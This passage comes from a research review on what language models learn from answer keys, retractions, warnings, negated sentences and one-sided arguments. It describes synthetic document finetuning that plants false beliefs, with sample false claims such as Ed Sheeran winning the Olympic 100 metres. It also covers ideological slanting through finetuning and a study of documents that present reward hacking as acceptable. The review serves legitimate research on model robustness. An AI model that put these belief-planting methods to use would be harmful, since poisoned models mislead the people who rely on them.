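The last row shows that models can sometimes join separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why this worked when joining two finetuned facts did not. The second row is also less certain than it looks, because *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models had trouble combining facts from training even when the facts were next to each other in the text.

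If both facts come from pretraining, as they would with most worksheets and keys, the evidence is harder to interpret because the corpus may also state the combined answer directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tried to exclude such cases. Models could still join some facts, but their success varied a lot with the kind of link between them, such as a country or a year. An item number is probably a poor link because many unrelated items share the same number.

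A study of small models suggests why this kind of recall fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on symbolic facts. They trained it on every fact individually, but used only some of the facts in two-step questions. The network could later answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only by itself.

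In this network, the lower layers found the linking item, and the upper layers had to use it to look up the second fact. When a fact appeared only by itself, the lower layers found the answer, so the upper layers learned to output it but not to look up the fact as a second step. Reusing the same layers for both steps largely solved the problem. In ordinary models, a bare verdict in an answer key is a fact of this kind, because it appears only by itself.

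Large-scale pretraining doesn't reliably teach this skill either. A November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series in which Ye and colleagues studied retry data, tested models with up to 8 billion weights after pretraining on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those other three was born. Both facts needed for the answer were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time. The largest models of the standard transformer design reached about 50%, and every other model stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the largest models' advantage over guessing.

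If a model does connect a worksheet to its key, it may do so by association rather than logic. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five models that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences from new facts. It associates things that occur together, whether or not one follows from the other. A model might therefore associate this treaty with the word "false" without learning which claim about it is false.

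### Retracted papers as a natural experiment

Scientific retractions are a rough test of this in real training data. A retraction notice is like an answer key, and it is usually in a different document from many copies of the claim. The notice names the paper, which makes it easier to match than an entry like "12: false". But it often gives only a verdict, and the original claim may remain in press reports, citations and older copies of the paper.

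In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online and were then retracted, corrected or seriously questioned. They gave GPT-4o-mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to judge the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

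They then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each one was true.

| Response to the claim | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Disputed or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

So about two-thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil was a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. Most of the other claims are harder to judge, because a retraction removes the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. The study also had no comparison group of similar claims from sound papers.

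The model consistently doubted or rejected five of the claims, and three of those were about Covid-19. Many documents dispute such claims directly, so the model may have learned the truth from them without connecting a notice to a paper. OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful about public health, so these results are only weak evidence that corrections work when they restate the truth.

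*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 27 to 120 billion weights and no internet access. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, the models recognised only 12 to 18% of the retractions. They almost never labelled a paper in good standing as retracted, with 28 false alarms against more than 48,000 correct answers.

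All three models identified 14 of the retractions, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced about 0.5 shared identifications. The models must therefore have learned something about those 14 in training. Thelwall suggests that models may forget the other retractions, or store them without connecting them to the papers' titles and abstracts. The second possibility would be another form of the answer-key problem. However, the models often replied that the text provided did not mention a retraction, so part of the failure may come from how they interpreted the question.

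The correction may also never have reached the model. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked public datasets for errors in EU laws, Internet standards and retracted papers that the responsible institutions had already corrected. An EU correction leaves the original publication unchanged and gives the replacement text separately, so a dataset that includes only the original has the error without the correction. For retractions, nobody has yet separated models that were trained on the notice but failed to use it from models that were never trained on it.

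Internet access helps less than one might expect. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools, some of which could search for sources, by asking five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers to questions about stem cells on retracted articles.

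Models seem to overreact to a withdrawal in the prompt, but to ignore most of those they saw only in training. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) gave models a reason for an answer and then withdrew that reason. On one dataset, models answering directly were right in 93% of cases where the withdrawal should have changed the answer, but in only 47% of cases where it should not have.

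### Three conditions for a correction

An answer key can also fail because its author shares the error. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied this in self-training, a form of finetuning in which a model writes exercises, answers them, and trains on the answers that match a key. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. The "beliefs" they studied are systematic errors on short test questions, and they did not check whether the model would defend those errors in an argument.

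Chauhan and colleagues first used LoRA to teach the model that "at most 7" means "fewer than 7". In each round of the loop, the model wrote thousands of exercises, each with a one-sentence description and a program to carry it out. It then tried to solve each exercise eight times from the description alone. They compared an answer key made by running the model's own program with one made by running a program that the original model, which had not been taught the error, wrote for the same description.

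Take the exercise "How many of the prices 4, 7, 7 and 9 are at most 7?" The right answer is 3, and a model with the error answers 1. For the loop to correct the error directly, the exercise must meet three conditions:

1. It must touch the belief. With the prices 4, 5 and 9, both readings give 2, so the exercise can't reveal the error.
2. The key must contradict the belief. Here it must be 3.
3. The model must sometimes find the right answer. The loop keeps an exercise only if between one and seven of the eight attempts match the key, and it trains only on matching attempts.

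The model's own program failed the second condition. In the first round of one run, its key contained the error in all 431 exercises that the researchers could check. Running a program reliably shows what the program does, but not whether its author misread the task.

The table shows results for two strengths of initial training, with two runs each. The last column covers lists that do not contain the limit, where the old belief gives the right answer.

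| Run | Right answers before the loop | After three rounds, own key | After three rounds, original model's key | Counts too high with the original model's key, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first | 3% | 0% | 58% | 7% → 38% |
| Strong, second | 3% | 1% | 28% | 6% → 24% |
| Weak, first | 5% | 2% | 23% | 1% → 24% |
| Weak, second | 5% | 3% | 29% | 1% → 18% |

The share of right answers never rose above 3% with the model's own answer key, but reached 23 to 58% with the original model's key. After six rounds, the best run reached 88%. The comparison favours the original model's key, because Chauhan and colleagues knew that the original model did not have the error. A developer who doesn't know which errors a model has would find it harder to choose a suitable model to write the key.

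A good key did not always correct the error. The researchers also taught the model to count from zero, so that it took "the second smallest" to mean the third, and it made this error in at least 99% of its answers. In the first round of one run, the original model's key was right for 395 of 428 such exercises, but only one exercise passed the filter. After six rounds, the error rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

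The third condition explains why. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one right answer in eight is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

This is about 8% at $p = 0.01$ and under 1% at $p = 0.001$, so a model that is more confident in an error trains on fewer corrections.

Ordinary pretraining has no such filter. If a key states that Germany signed the treaty in 1919, the model trains on that sentence even if it would never have generated it. The lower the probability the model assigns to "1919", the higher the loss and the stronger the correction. The first two conditions do have counterparts in pretraining, since the text must still bear on the false claim and contradict it. A bare "12: false" contradicts the claim only if the reader has the worksheet.

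### When fixing one error creates another

The last column of the table shows that as the model learned to include prices equal to the limit, it also began to include prices above it. In one answer, it listed 17 among the prices that are "at most 16". Chauhan and colleagues call this a replacement rule, a new false rule that gives the right answer where the old one failed but the wrong answer on nearby cases that the old one got right.

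The exercises may have encouraged it. Of 10,924 exercises about "at most", only four had a list that did not contain the limit. In the rest, two rules fit the corrections equally well. One is to count everything up to and including the limit, and the other is to keep counting until the first price equal to or above it. With the prices 4, 7, 7 and 9 and a limit of 7, both can give 3. With the prices 4, 5 and 9 and the same limit, the first gives 2 and the second gives 3.

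Bad reasoning may also have got through the filter, which checked only final answers. Among 840 training solutions that the researchers could analyse, 11% included a price above the limit and still reached the right total. The original lessons may have contributed too, because every list they used contained the limit. The study can't separate the effects of these possible causes.

In the best run, after six rounds, the model correctly answered 88% of the cases where the old belief was wrong, but its score on lists without the limit fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. A test that used only cases where the old belief was wrong would not have shown this drop. Chauhan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction on "neighbours", similar questions that the old belief already answered correctly.

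In the history worksheet example, a model that learned from the key to change the treaty's date to 1919 might also change the date of the armistice, which Germany signed in November 1918. A test that covered only the treaty would count this as a complete success.

Other errors in the study show that replacement rules appear in some cases but not all. The original model already made some mistakes about Python, the programming language of the exercises. For example, it usually rounded 54.5 to 55, whereas Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number and gives 54. Training on a program's output, which is the right key here, cut this error from about 61% to 4% in both runs. In one run but not the other, the model then started to get other ties wrong, rounding some odd cases towards zero. A similar side effect for remainders in division also appeared in one run of a comparison model that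 had never trained on the relevant exercises, so the corrections can't be its only cause.

Adding neighbours to the training exercises might prevent the new error, but the attempt to test this failed. Chauhan and colleagues asked the model to write exercises in which the limit was missing from the list, but the limit was in the list in all 2,061 exercises they could check. The model often changed the description instead, for instance by adding that "the cap itself does not count", which made the false reading correct for that exercise. The original model, given the same request, left the limit out of the list in 27% of its exercises, but added such clauses to others. An answer key that follows such a description will agree with the error, however reliable the key's author is.

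## Does a warning that the text is false protect the model?

In finetuning, a warning gives a model little protection. Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters learned most false claims as true even when every training document labeled the claim false, a failure that researchers call negation neglect. Some methods prevented it, including chats with instructions to pretend and a module that alters the training signal. Models learn from their pretraining corpora that famous fiction is fiction, but no published experiment appears to have tested explicit warnings in pretraining.

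### How to make a model believe something false

Most of the evidence comes from synthetic document finetuning, the method that made a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F. Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that world might contain, such as news articles and textbooks. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per claim.

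Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim to something else.

The 24 claims fall into four classes, according to how much the model already knows that contradicts them:

| Class | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | New Zealand has a third main island | basic knowledge |
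| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | technical knowledge |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | some news reports |
| Events after the data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days | nothing the model has read |

Slocum and colleagues use three criteria for belief: generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, they trained a model on the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, then asked it to improve a trading program. The model built the idea into the code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it.

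To test how robust the false beliefs were, the researchers told the finetuned models that they had just been trained on something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. Letting a 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer made no consistent difference.

To test how the model represented the claims internally, they trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell true statements from false ones, using 200 statements on unrelated subjects. They then applied the classifier to the planted claims. Outside the egregious class, it mostly marked the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

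In a stricter version of this test, on a model with 8 billion weights, the classifier was trained on some planted claims and tested on others. The classifier could still pick out most planted falsehoods, so the model did not store them exactly as it stores real knowledge. The classifier failed on all the claims about events after the training data ends and on three of the five about earlier events.

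Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious claims needed more. A single worksheet with a planted error is far below that amount. Even a much larger set of documents may not produce a belief that governs behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same 70-billion-weight Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) as acceptable. The training did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to reward-hack.

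### Warnings on every document

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document to test whether a model discounts text it has reason to distrust. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

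All of these weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. The result was the same when the researchers trained models on chats instead of documents and put the warning in the user's or the assistant's turn. Yet when they asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and identified the text as false.

The models could often recognise the documents as artificial even without a warning. The original Llama model rated the documents on most of the claims as highly synthetic but still learned from them. Training it beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the whole method made no difference. There is also little reason to expect size alone to help, since larger models believed unlabelled claims at least as strongly as smaller ones in the families that Slocum and colleagues tested.

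One instruction did block the belief. The researchers trained a model on chats that began with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. In it, they listed the false claims, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt and asked about the claims, the model no longer gave the false answers. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked less well. It prevented belief in the egregious claims, but for the others it mainly helped on a test where the model chooses between full descriptions of the true and false versions.

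*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), a later study, found that warnings had even less effect on a smaller model. Penman used documents from Mayne and colleagues, who named negation neglect. About 10,000 of the documents presuppose that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another set describes an invented dentist in Portland. Penman used LoRA to finetune Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents with strongly worded warnings before and after the text. The study also included short training runs on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects.

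The models finetuned on documents with warnings treated the claims as false in only about 9% of their answers, compared with about 15% for models trained on the same documents without any warning. On the Sheeran claim, the figure was 22% with or without the warning. Penman counts an answer as belief if it accepts the premise, so a model that makes up the dentist's opening hours fails the test even if it never states that the dentist exists.

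The Sheeran result seems to conflict with the finding that warnings help against egregious claims. This may be because Qwen3-8B had learned little about the actual race, so the claim contradicted less of what it had learned than a false law of gravity would. The two studies also differ in model size and in how they score answers, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

### Why a readable warning leaves little trace

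When a warning is in the prompt, the model can still read it while answering. If the model saw the warning only during training, it later gets the question without the warning, so the warning can affect the answer only through what the weights retain of it. A small calculation shows why they may retain little.

Suppose that a model completes "The 2024 Olympic 100 metres champion is" with "Ed Sheeran" with log-odds

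$$z = -4 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + b\,w$$

Here $w$ is 1 if the context contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ apply to features present in either case, such as the mention of the Olympics, the race and the champion. All four weights start at zero, so the model initially gives Sheeran a probability of 1.8%.

Every training document has a warning, so $w$ is always 1. Each training step raises all four weights by the same amount, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. When each weight has reached 2, $z$ is 4 and the model predicts the claim with 98% probability in a document with a warning. Without the warning, $z$ is 2 and the probability is still 88%.

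The result changes if the training set also includes documents that have no warning and in which the real champion wins. Training on those documents lowers the $a$ weights and leaves $b$ to account for the difference. The fraction exercises headed "Find the mistake" had this contrast, because texts without the heading gave the right answer to the same sum. The warning experiments included no such contrasting documents. Real networks do more than add four numbers, but the same ambiguity arises when the warning is always present.

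The training loss on the warning's own words doesn't help much either. A model soon learns to predict a standard warning, while thousands of different documents keep training it to expect the claim. Predicting the word "false" at the top of a page is also a different task from answering "no" to a question about Sheeran. To use the warning when answering, the model would have to recall a document that the question doesn't mention, as it would with a separate answer key. Penman suggests that the warning may be too small a share of the tokens. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues found that there are weights with which the model heeds the warning, but that further finetuning moves the model away from them.

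Warnings are probably one case of a wider difference between how models use information in a prompt and how they learn it from training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large models the same new information either in a prompt or through finetuning. In some cases, such as questions that required a simple deduction, the models generalised better from the prompt. Adding inferences that a model had drawn in context to the finetuning data improved the results. For a document marked as false, this would mean also training on what follows from its being false, such as "Ed Sheeran has never run in the Olympics".

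It is still unclear why the instruction to pretend worked. Slocum and colleagues think that a part of the model that handles role-play absorbed the training, leaving its ordinary beliefs unchanged. But their system prompt also contained the false claims, so the model could predict the answers from the prompt and had less need to store anything.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) give some support for this second explanation in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Before each document they put a tag that stated its false fact, and they excluded the tag from the loss. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, the model believed a fact only when the tag was in its prompt. At the two higher rates, it also believed the fact without the tag. So stating a claim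 in the context during training can keep the model from believing it elsewhere, but only if the learning rate is low.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning that Slocum and colleagues used also summarised the false claim and did not protect the model. The order to pretend and the chat format seem to matter in combination. In documents, the order gave only partial protection, and in chats, a warning without the order weakened only the egregious claims. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is often unclear whether a prompt makes a model play a part or changes what it believes, which is a reason for caution about the role-play account.

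### Changing the gradient instead of the text

Penman's own remedy leaves the documents unlabelled and changes what the model learns from them. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which states how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights accordingly. Penman adds a set of small networks called Goggles that edit this gradient. They work as follows:

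1. The model reads a false document and computes the ordinary gradient for its LoRA matrices.
2. For every token, each small network takes in the activations that enter its LoRA matrices, the gradient at their output, and what the LoRA currently adds to the model's calculation.
3. From these it computes a correction and averages it over the document.
4. Training adds the correction to the gradient and updates the LoRA.

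With $\phi_k$ for the LoRA weights after step $k$, $g_k$ for the ordinary gradient and $\hat{r}_k$ for the correction, each update is

$$\phi_k = \text{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + \hat{r}_k)$$

where Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into changes of weights. After training, the developer removes the Goggles, and what remains is a normal LoRA.

The small networks have to learn which corrections to make. For this, Penman uses a "teacher", which is the same Qwen model with the false document in its prompt, a note that the content is fictional, and the corresponding real fact. Asked about an invented material called Crysolene-7, the teacher describes it but adds that neither the material nor its discoverer exists. A "student" trains on the documents through the Goggles and then has to answer the same questions with nothing in its prompt. The Goggles' own weights $\psi$ change so as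 to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_s \left[\text{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\,\text{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\right]$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The claim term compares the student with the teacher on questions about the documents. The locality term compares the student with the original model on unrelated questions, to keep the Goggles from making the student call everything fictional. Penman weights the two terms equally ($\lambda = 1$) and sums them over several points $s$ in the student's training.

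This process covered about 4,000 invented subjects and four larger sets of documents, none of which appeared in the tests. The students' training runs began at 20 steps and grew to as many as 300. Without that gradual increase, the finished Goggles left the model resisting the Sheeran claim only 32% of the time and ruined its scores on general tests.

The table shows how often models treated the claims as false. The second version of the Goggles teaches the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planted the documents as a test.

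| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 novelists | 50 other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "planted by Redwood" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Distillation | 95% | 100% | – | – |

Penman puts the overall figure for Goggles at about 91%. The four scores for the "fictional" version average 88%, and those for the Redwood version average 95%. On the Sheeran and dentist documents, resistance lasted through all 656 training steps. After training, the model scored close to the original on TruthfulQA and a test of graduate-level science, and its knowledge of real facts related to the invented subjects hardly changed.

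Distillation, the most instructive comparison, uses the same kind of teacher as Goggles, but during the training on the false documents themselves. The model trains on each document in the ordinary way, while a second term in the loss pulls its answers towards those of a teacher that is given a warning that the document is fiction. This worked about as well as Goggles on Sheeran and better on the dentist. (An appendix to the paper puts distillation's Sheeran score at 90%.) Distillation can therefore also teach a model that a document is false. Unlike simply putting a warning in the document, both methods train the model towards answers that take the warning into account.

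Distillation and goggles differ mainly in the resources they need. Distillation needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject, and Penman estimates that the 74 novelists and other small subjects would have required about 1,000 questions. Goggles need no further questions once made, but making one set took about 190 hours of computing on H100s, a type of high-end chip. A developer must repeat that for each base model, each LoRA set-up and each message, such as "fictional" or "planted by Redwood". For a handful of false documents, distillation probably needs fewer resources.

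Penman tested Goggles on only one 8-billion-weight model and only with LoRA, so it is unknown whether they would work in pretraining or when training changes all the weights. They also seem sensitive to the learning rate. Penman reports that the model doesn't pick up the "fictional" message if the rate is lower than the one the Goggles trained with, but this is hard to reconcile with the Sheeran and dentist runs, where the method worked at a tenth of that rate. The tests also covered only models' answers to questions. A model could call Sheeran's victory fictional and still rely on it in a task such as writing a sports database, a kind of indirect use that Slocum and colleagues check.

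A more basic difficulty with teaching material is deciding which documents go through the Goggles. This is straightforward for a set of invented stories, but harder for a worksheet with nine true statements and one false one. Penman did not test documents of that kind.

### "Not" inside the sentence

A teacher can also put the denial into the claim itself, as in "Germany did not sign the Treaty of Versailles in 1918". The model then learns to expect "did not sign" after "Germany", so the text never directly trains it to continue "Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in" with 1918. The model may still associate the treaty with 1918 and lose the "not".

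Older models often made this kind of error. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models trained to fill in missing words tended to complete "A robin is not a" with "bird". Finetuning them on more negated sentences, with the ordinary training objective, made them much less likely to predict the negated word. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty to the loss whenever BERT, an early language model, assigned probability to a word that the sentence ruled out. After this training, BERT's top answer was wrong only 4% of the time on a test of negated facts.

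In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), researchers continued pretraining several models with an objective designed around negation, and the models got better at understanding negation. When the researchers used a general objective instead, performance was much lower, often below that of the original models.

Whether pretraining teaches a model to handle "not" correctly seems to depend on the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested statements about which country a city is in. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open model families, the internal signal for truth tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. These models judged the negated statements badly until supervised finetuning corrected their answers. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged them correctly. Since Penman found negation neglect in the Qwen3 family,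 a model can judge short negated statements correctly and still fail to learn from a warning.

Even recent chat models have trouble acting on negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. Models that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, and more often when they were confident in the original answer. Yoon and colleagues found that the networks respond to "not" by weakening the original answer and promoting a favourite alternative, but that a model can still give the original answer if it was strongly supported.

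*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), however, found that models both suppress the original idea and construct a separate representation of its negation, and that construction matters more. Their relative importance may depend on the task, since a model asked to name something that is not the capital of Spain has to come up with a replacement. If suppression is the main mechanism, repeating a false claim often would make a later "not" less effective.

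These studies all test how a model handles a negation in its prompt or in a short test sentence, but none trains a model on new claims that the text denies and then tests whether the model treats those claims as true. They make it plausible, but don't show, that a denial inside the sentence works better than a warning at the top of the page.

### Models know that Harry Potter is fiction

One objection is that ordinary language models don't mistake novels for fact. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely Qwen3-14B was to call various people and things "real" rather than "fictional". The model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, even though its training text must have included a lot of writing that describes Hogwarts as if it existed. If the model learned in pretraining to separate stories from facts, perhaps it can do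 the same with a worksheet that carries a warning.

One reply is that the warning experiments came too late in training. Nutter and colleagues applied synthetic document finetuning to the finished chat model, using documents about AI systems with certain hidden behaviours. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but the probability the model gave to his being real rose to 55%. They call this "reality drift". A model in this state might accept an invented dentist partly because it has become worse at recognising made-up things in general.

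The drift almost disappeared when they trained the model on such documents before its chat training, which is closer to real pretraining. Belief in unrelated made-up things was only five points higher than in a comparison model that had not seen the documents. But the model still believed in the companies and people invented for the documents, with an average probability of 94 to 95%, against 53% in the comparison model. The documents carried no warnings, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have worked better at that stage.

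The same researchers offer a way to find out without repeating the chat training. They train a LoRA on the pretrained model and add the resulting changes to the finished chat model. On five false claims from Mayne and colleagues, this produced a belief score of 82 out of 100, compared with 93 for direct finetuning of the chat model, and avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things. Repeating the test with warnings on the documents, which nobody appears to have done yet, would show how much of negation neglect comes from finetuning a finished model.

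A stronger reply, to my mind the decisive one, concerns what else is in the corpus.

Reviews, encyclopedia articles and interviews with the author state in many ways that Harry Potter is a character in a series of novels, while histories of British schools don't mention Hogwarts. Besides labeling the stories as fiction, these texts provide the contrast that the warning experiments lacked. They also state the conclusion outright, much as the teacher's answers do in distillation.

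Unlike a planted error, fiction also has its own category in a model's knowledge. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional places and medicines separately, because a model may recognise them from its training although they are neither true nor false of the real world. The claim that Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1918 is about the real world and contradicts the correct date, and no reviewer or encyclopedia will ever identify that worksheet item as an invention. If the model gets the date right, the most likely reason is that other texts give 1919, whether or not the worksheet carried a warning.

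## What does a model learn from arguments for assigned sides?

Text that argues for only one side can shift the opinions a model expresses, even when every fact in it is accurate. Training on both sides seems safer, since pretraining on maths pages rewritten as debates improved a model's maths without lowering its TruthfulQA score. Rewarding a model for winning debates is riskier, because it usually led to more misleading claims when nobody argued back. No published study appears to have trained a model on school debate briefs, so the evidence comes from news, social media, generated dialogues and debates between models.

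### True facts, chosen for one side

Suppose a teacher assigns one pupil to argue for a tax on sugary drinks and another to argue against it. The first lists places where sales fell after such a tax. The second points out that the tax takes a larger share of income from poorer families. Both arguments may be accurate, and perhaps neither pupil believes the conclusion they were assigned. The pupil who has to defend 2/5 in a class debate is an unusual case, because that conclusion is plainly false.

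A model trained on briefs written for assigned sides may learn few false facts, but it could still learn which evidence to mention and how confident to sound. The effect probably depends on whether the model is trained on both sides' briefs, trained on only one side's, or rewarded for beating the other side.

### Reading one side

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small early language models, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sets of both news and Reddit posts. They then measured how far each model agreed with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives social and economic scores, each from −10 to 10.

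Most of the shifts were small. The largest came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news by 0.64. Training on more text and for more passes did not push the model to either extreme.

The slant also affected performance on other tasks. The original RoBERTa detected misinformation with a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 88.6% after training on left-leaning news and 86.0% after training on right-leaning Reddit posts. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions were less sensitive to misinformation from outlets that shared their slant. Overall accuracy in detecting hate speech changed by less than a percentage point.

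RoBERTa's political score depends on which word it puts in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", which is far from a test of belief. Surveys of chat models have another problem, because later training teaches these models to give balanced answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) strengthened partisan features inside the base and chat versions of one model. On politically charged prompts, the base version then wrote partisan text, while the chat version stayed balanced. The paper concludes that the partisan structure survives beneath the chat version's balanced answers. The paper's internal score shifted equally in both versions, but that score depends only on the features the researchers added, so it would have shifted by the same amount whatever either model wrote.

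Finetuning can move a model's opinions with far less text. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that slanted answers on one topic shifted a model's answers on others, and that larger models were more susceptible. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, showed that a slant can spread to other topics even when the answers are factually defensible. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose with either a right-leaning or left-leaning slant. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Putting five of the examples in a prompt had the same effect, but much weaker.

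The arguments may not be the main cause of the shift in a model's politics. Graham and colleagues asked 85 leading questions that invite hard-right views and had another model score how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09, and the one trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28. But a model trained on 100 answers about music that expressed a preference for country scored 0.65. Those answers mention no parties, politicians or policies, so the model probably inferred what sort of person was speaking and adopted the politics it associated with that person. If so, a debate brief might do less harm when the text shows that the speaker did not choose the side.

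Another of their datasets is closer to a debate brief. It contains 50 pieces of marketing advice for food supplements, in which every claim has research support but the selection of claims favours the product. Finetuning on it lowered the model's score on a test of pushing back against users with dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.59. Accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine lowered the score to 0.58, and outright pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10. Slant and tone therefore had a measurable effect, but false content had a much larger one.

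One-sided arguments in a prompt also affect a model's answers. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models agreed more often with the side the arguments supported, and that the size of the increase depended on how the researchers presented the arguments and asked the question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), debate and persuasion changed both models' stated beliefs and their behavior, but the two changes only partly matched. A model given a persuasive brief may therefore repeat the brief's conclusion without acting on it.

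### Reading both sides

The best pretraining evidence on two-sided text comes from Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *MIND*, a project at NVIDIA. They had a 70-billion-weight Llama model rewrite mathematical web pages as conversations in seven styles. They then took a 7-billion-weight model already trained on 700 billion tokens and continued its pretraining on 50 billion more. About two-thirds of these came from the maths pages, either in their original form or rewritten.

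| Form of the maths pages | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0% | 45.9% | 37.0% |
| Plain rephrasing | 11.7% | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Two professors | 13.5% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| Layman and expert | 17.7% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| Interview | 20.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
| Two students | 21.3% | 48.8% | 44.1% |
| Teacher and student | 22.7% | 47.9% | 44.9% |
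| Debate | 24.0% | 47.6% | 45.5% |
| Joint problem-solving | 24.7% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

Debate was among the best conversation styles for maths, and only the style with two professors brought almost no benefit. Akter and colleagues suggest that the professors assumed too much shared knowledge and left out explanations. The professors' conversations were also the closest to the original text. In the other styles, one speaker had to explain things to the other, or two non-experts had to work them out together.

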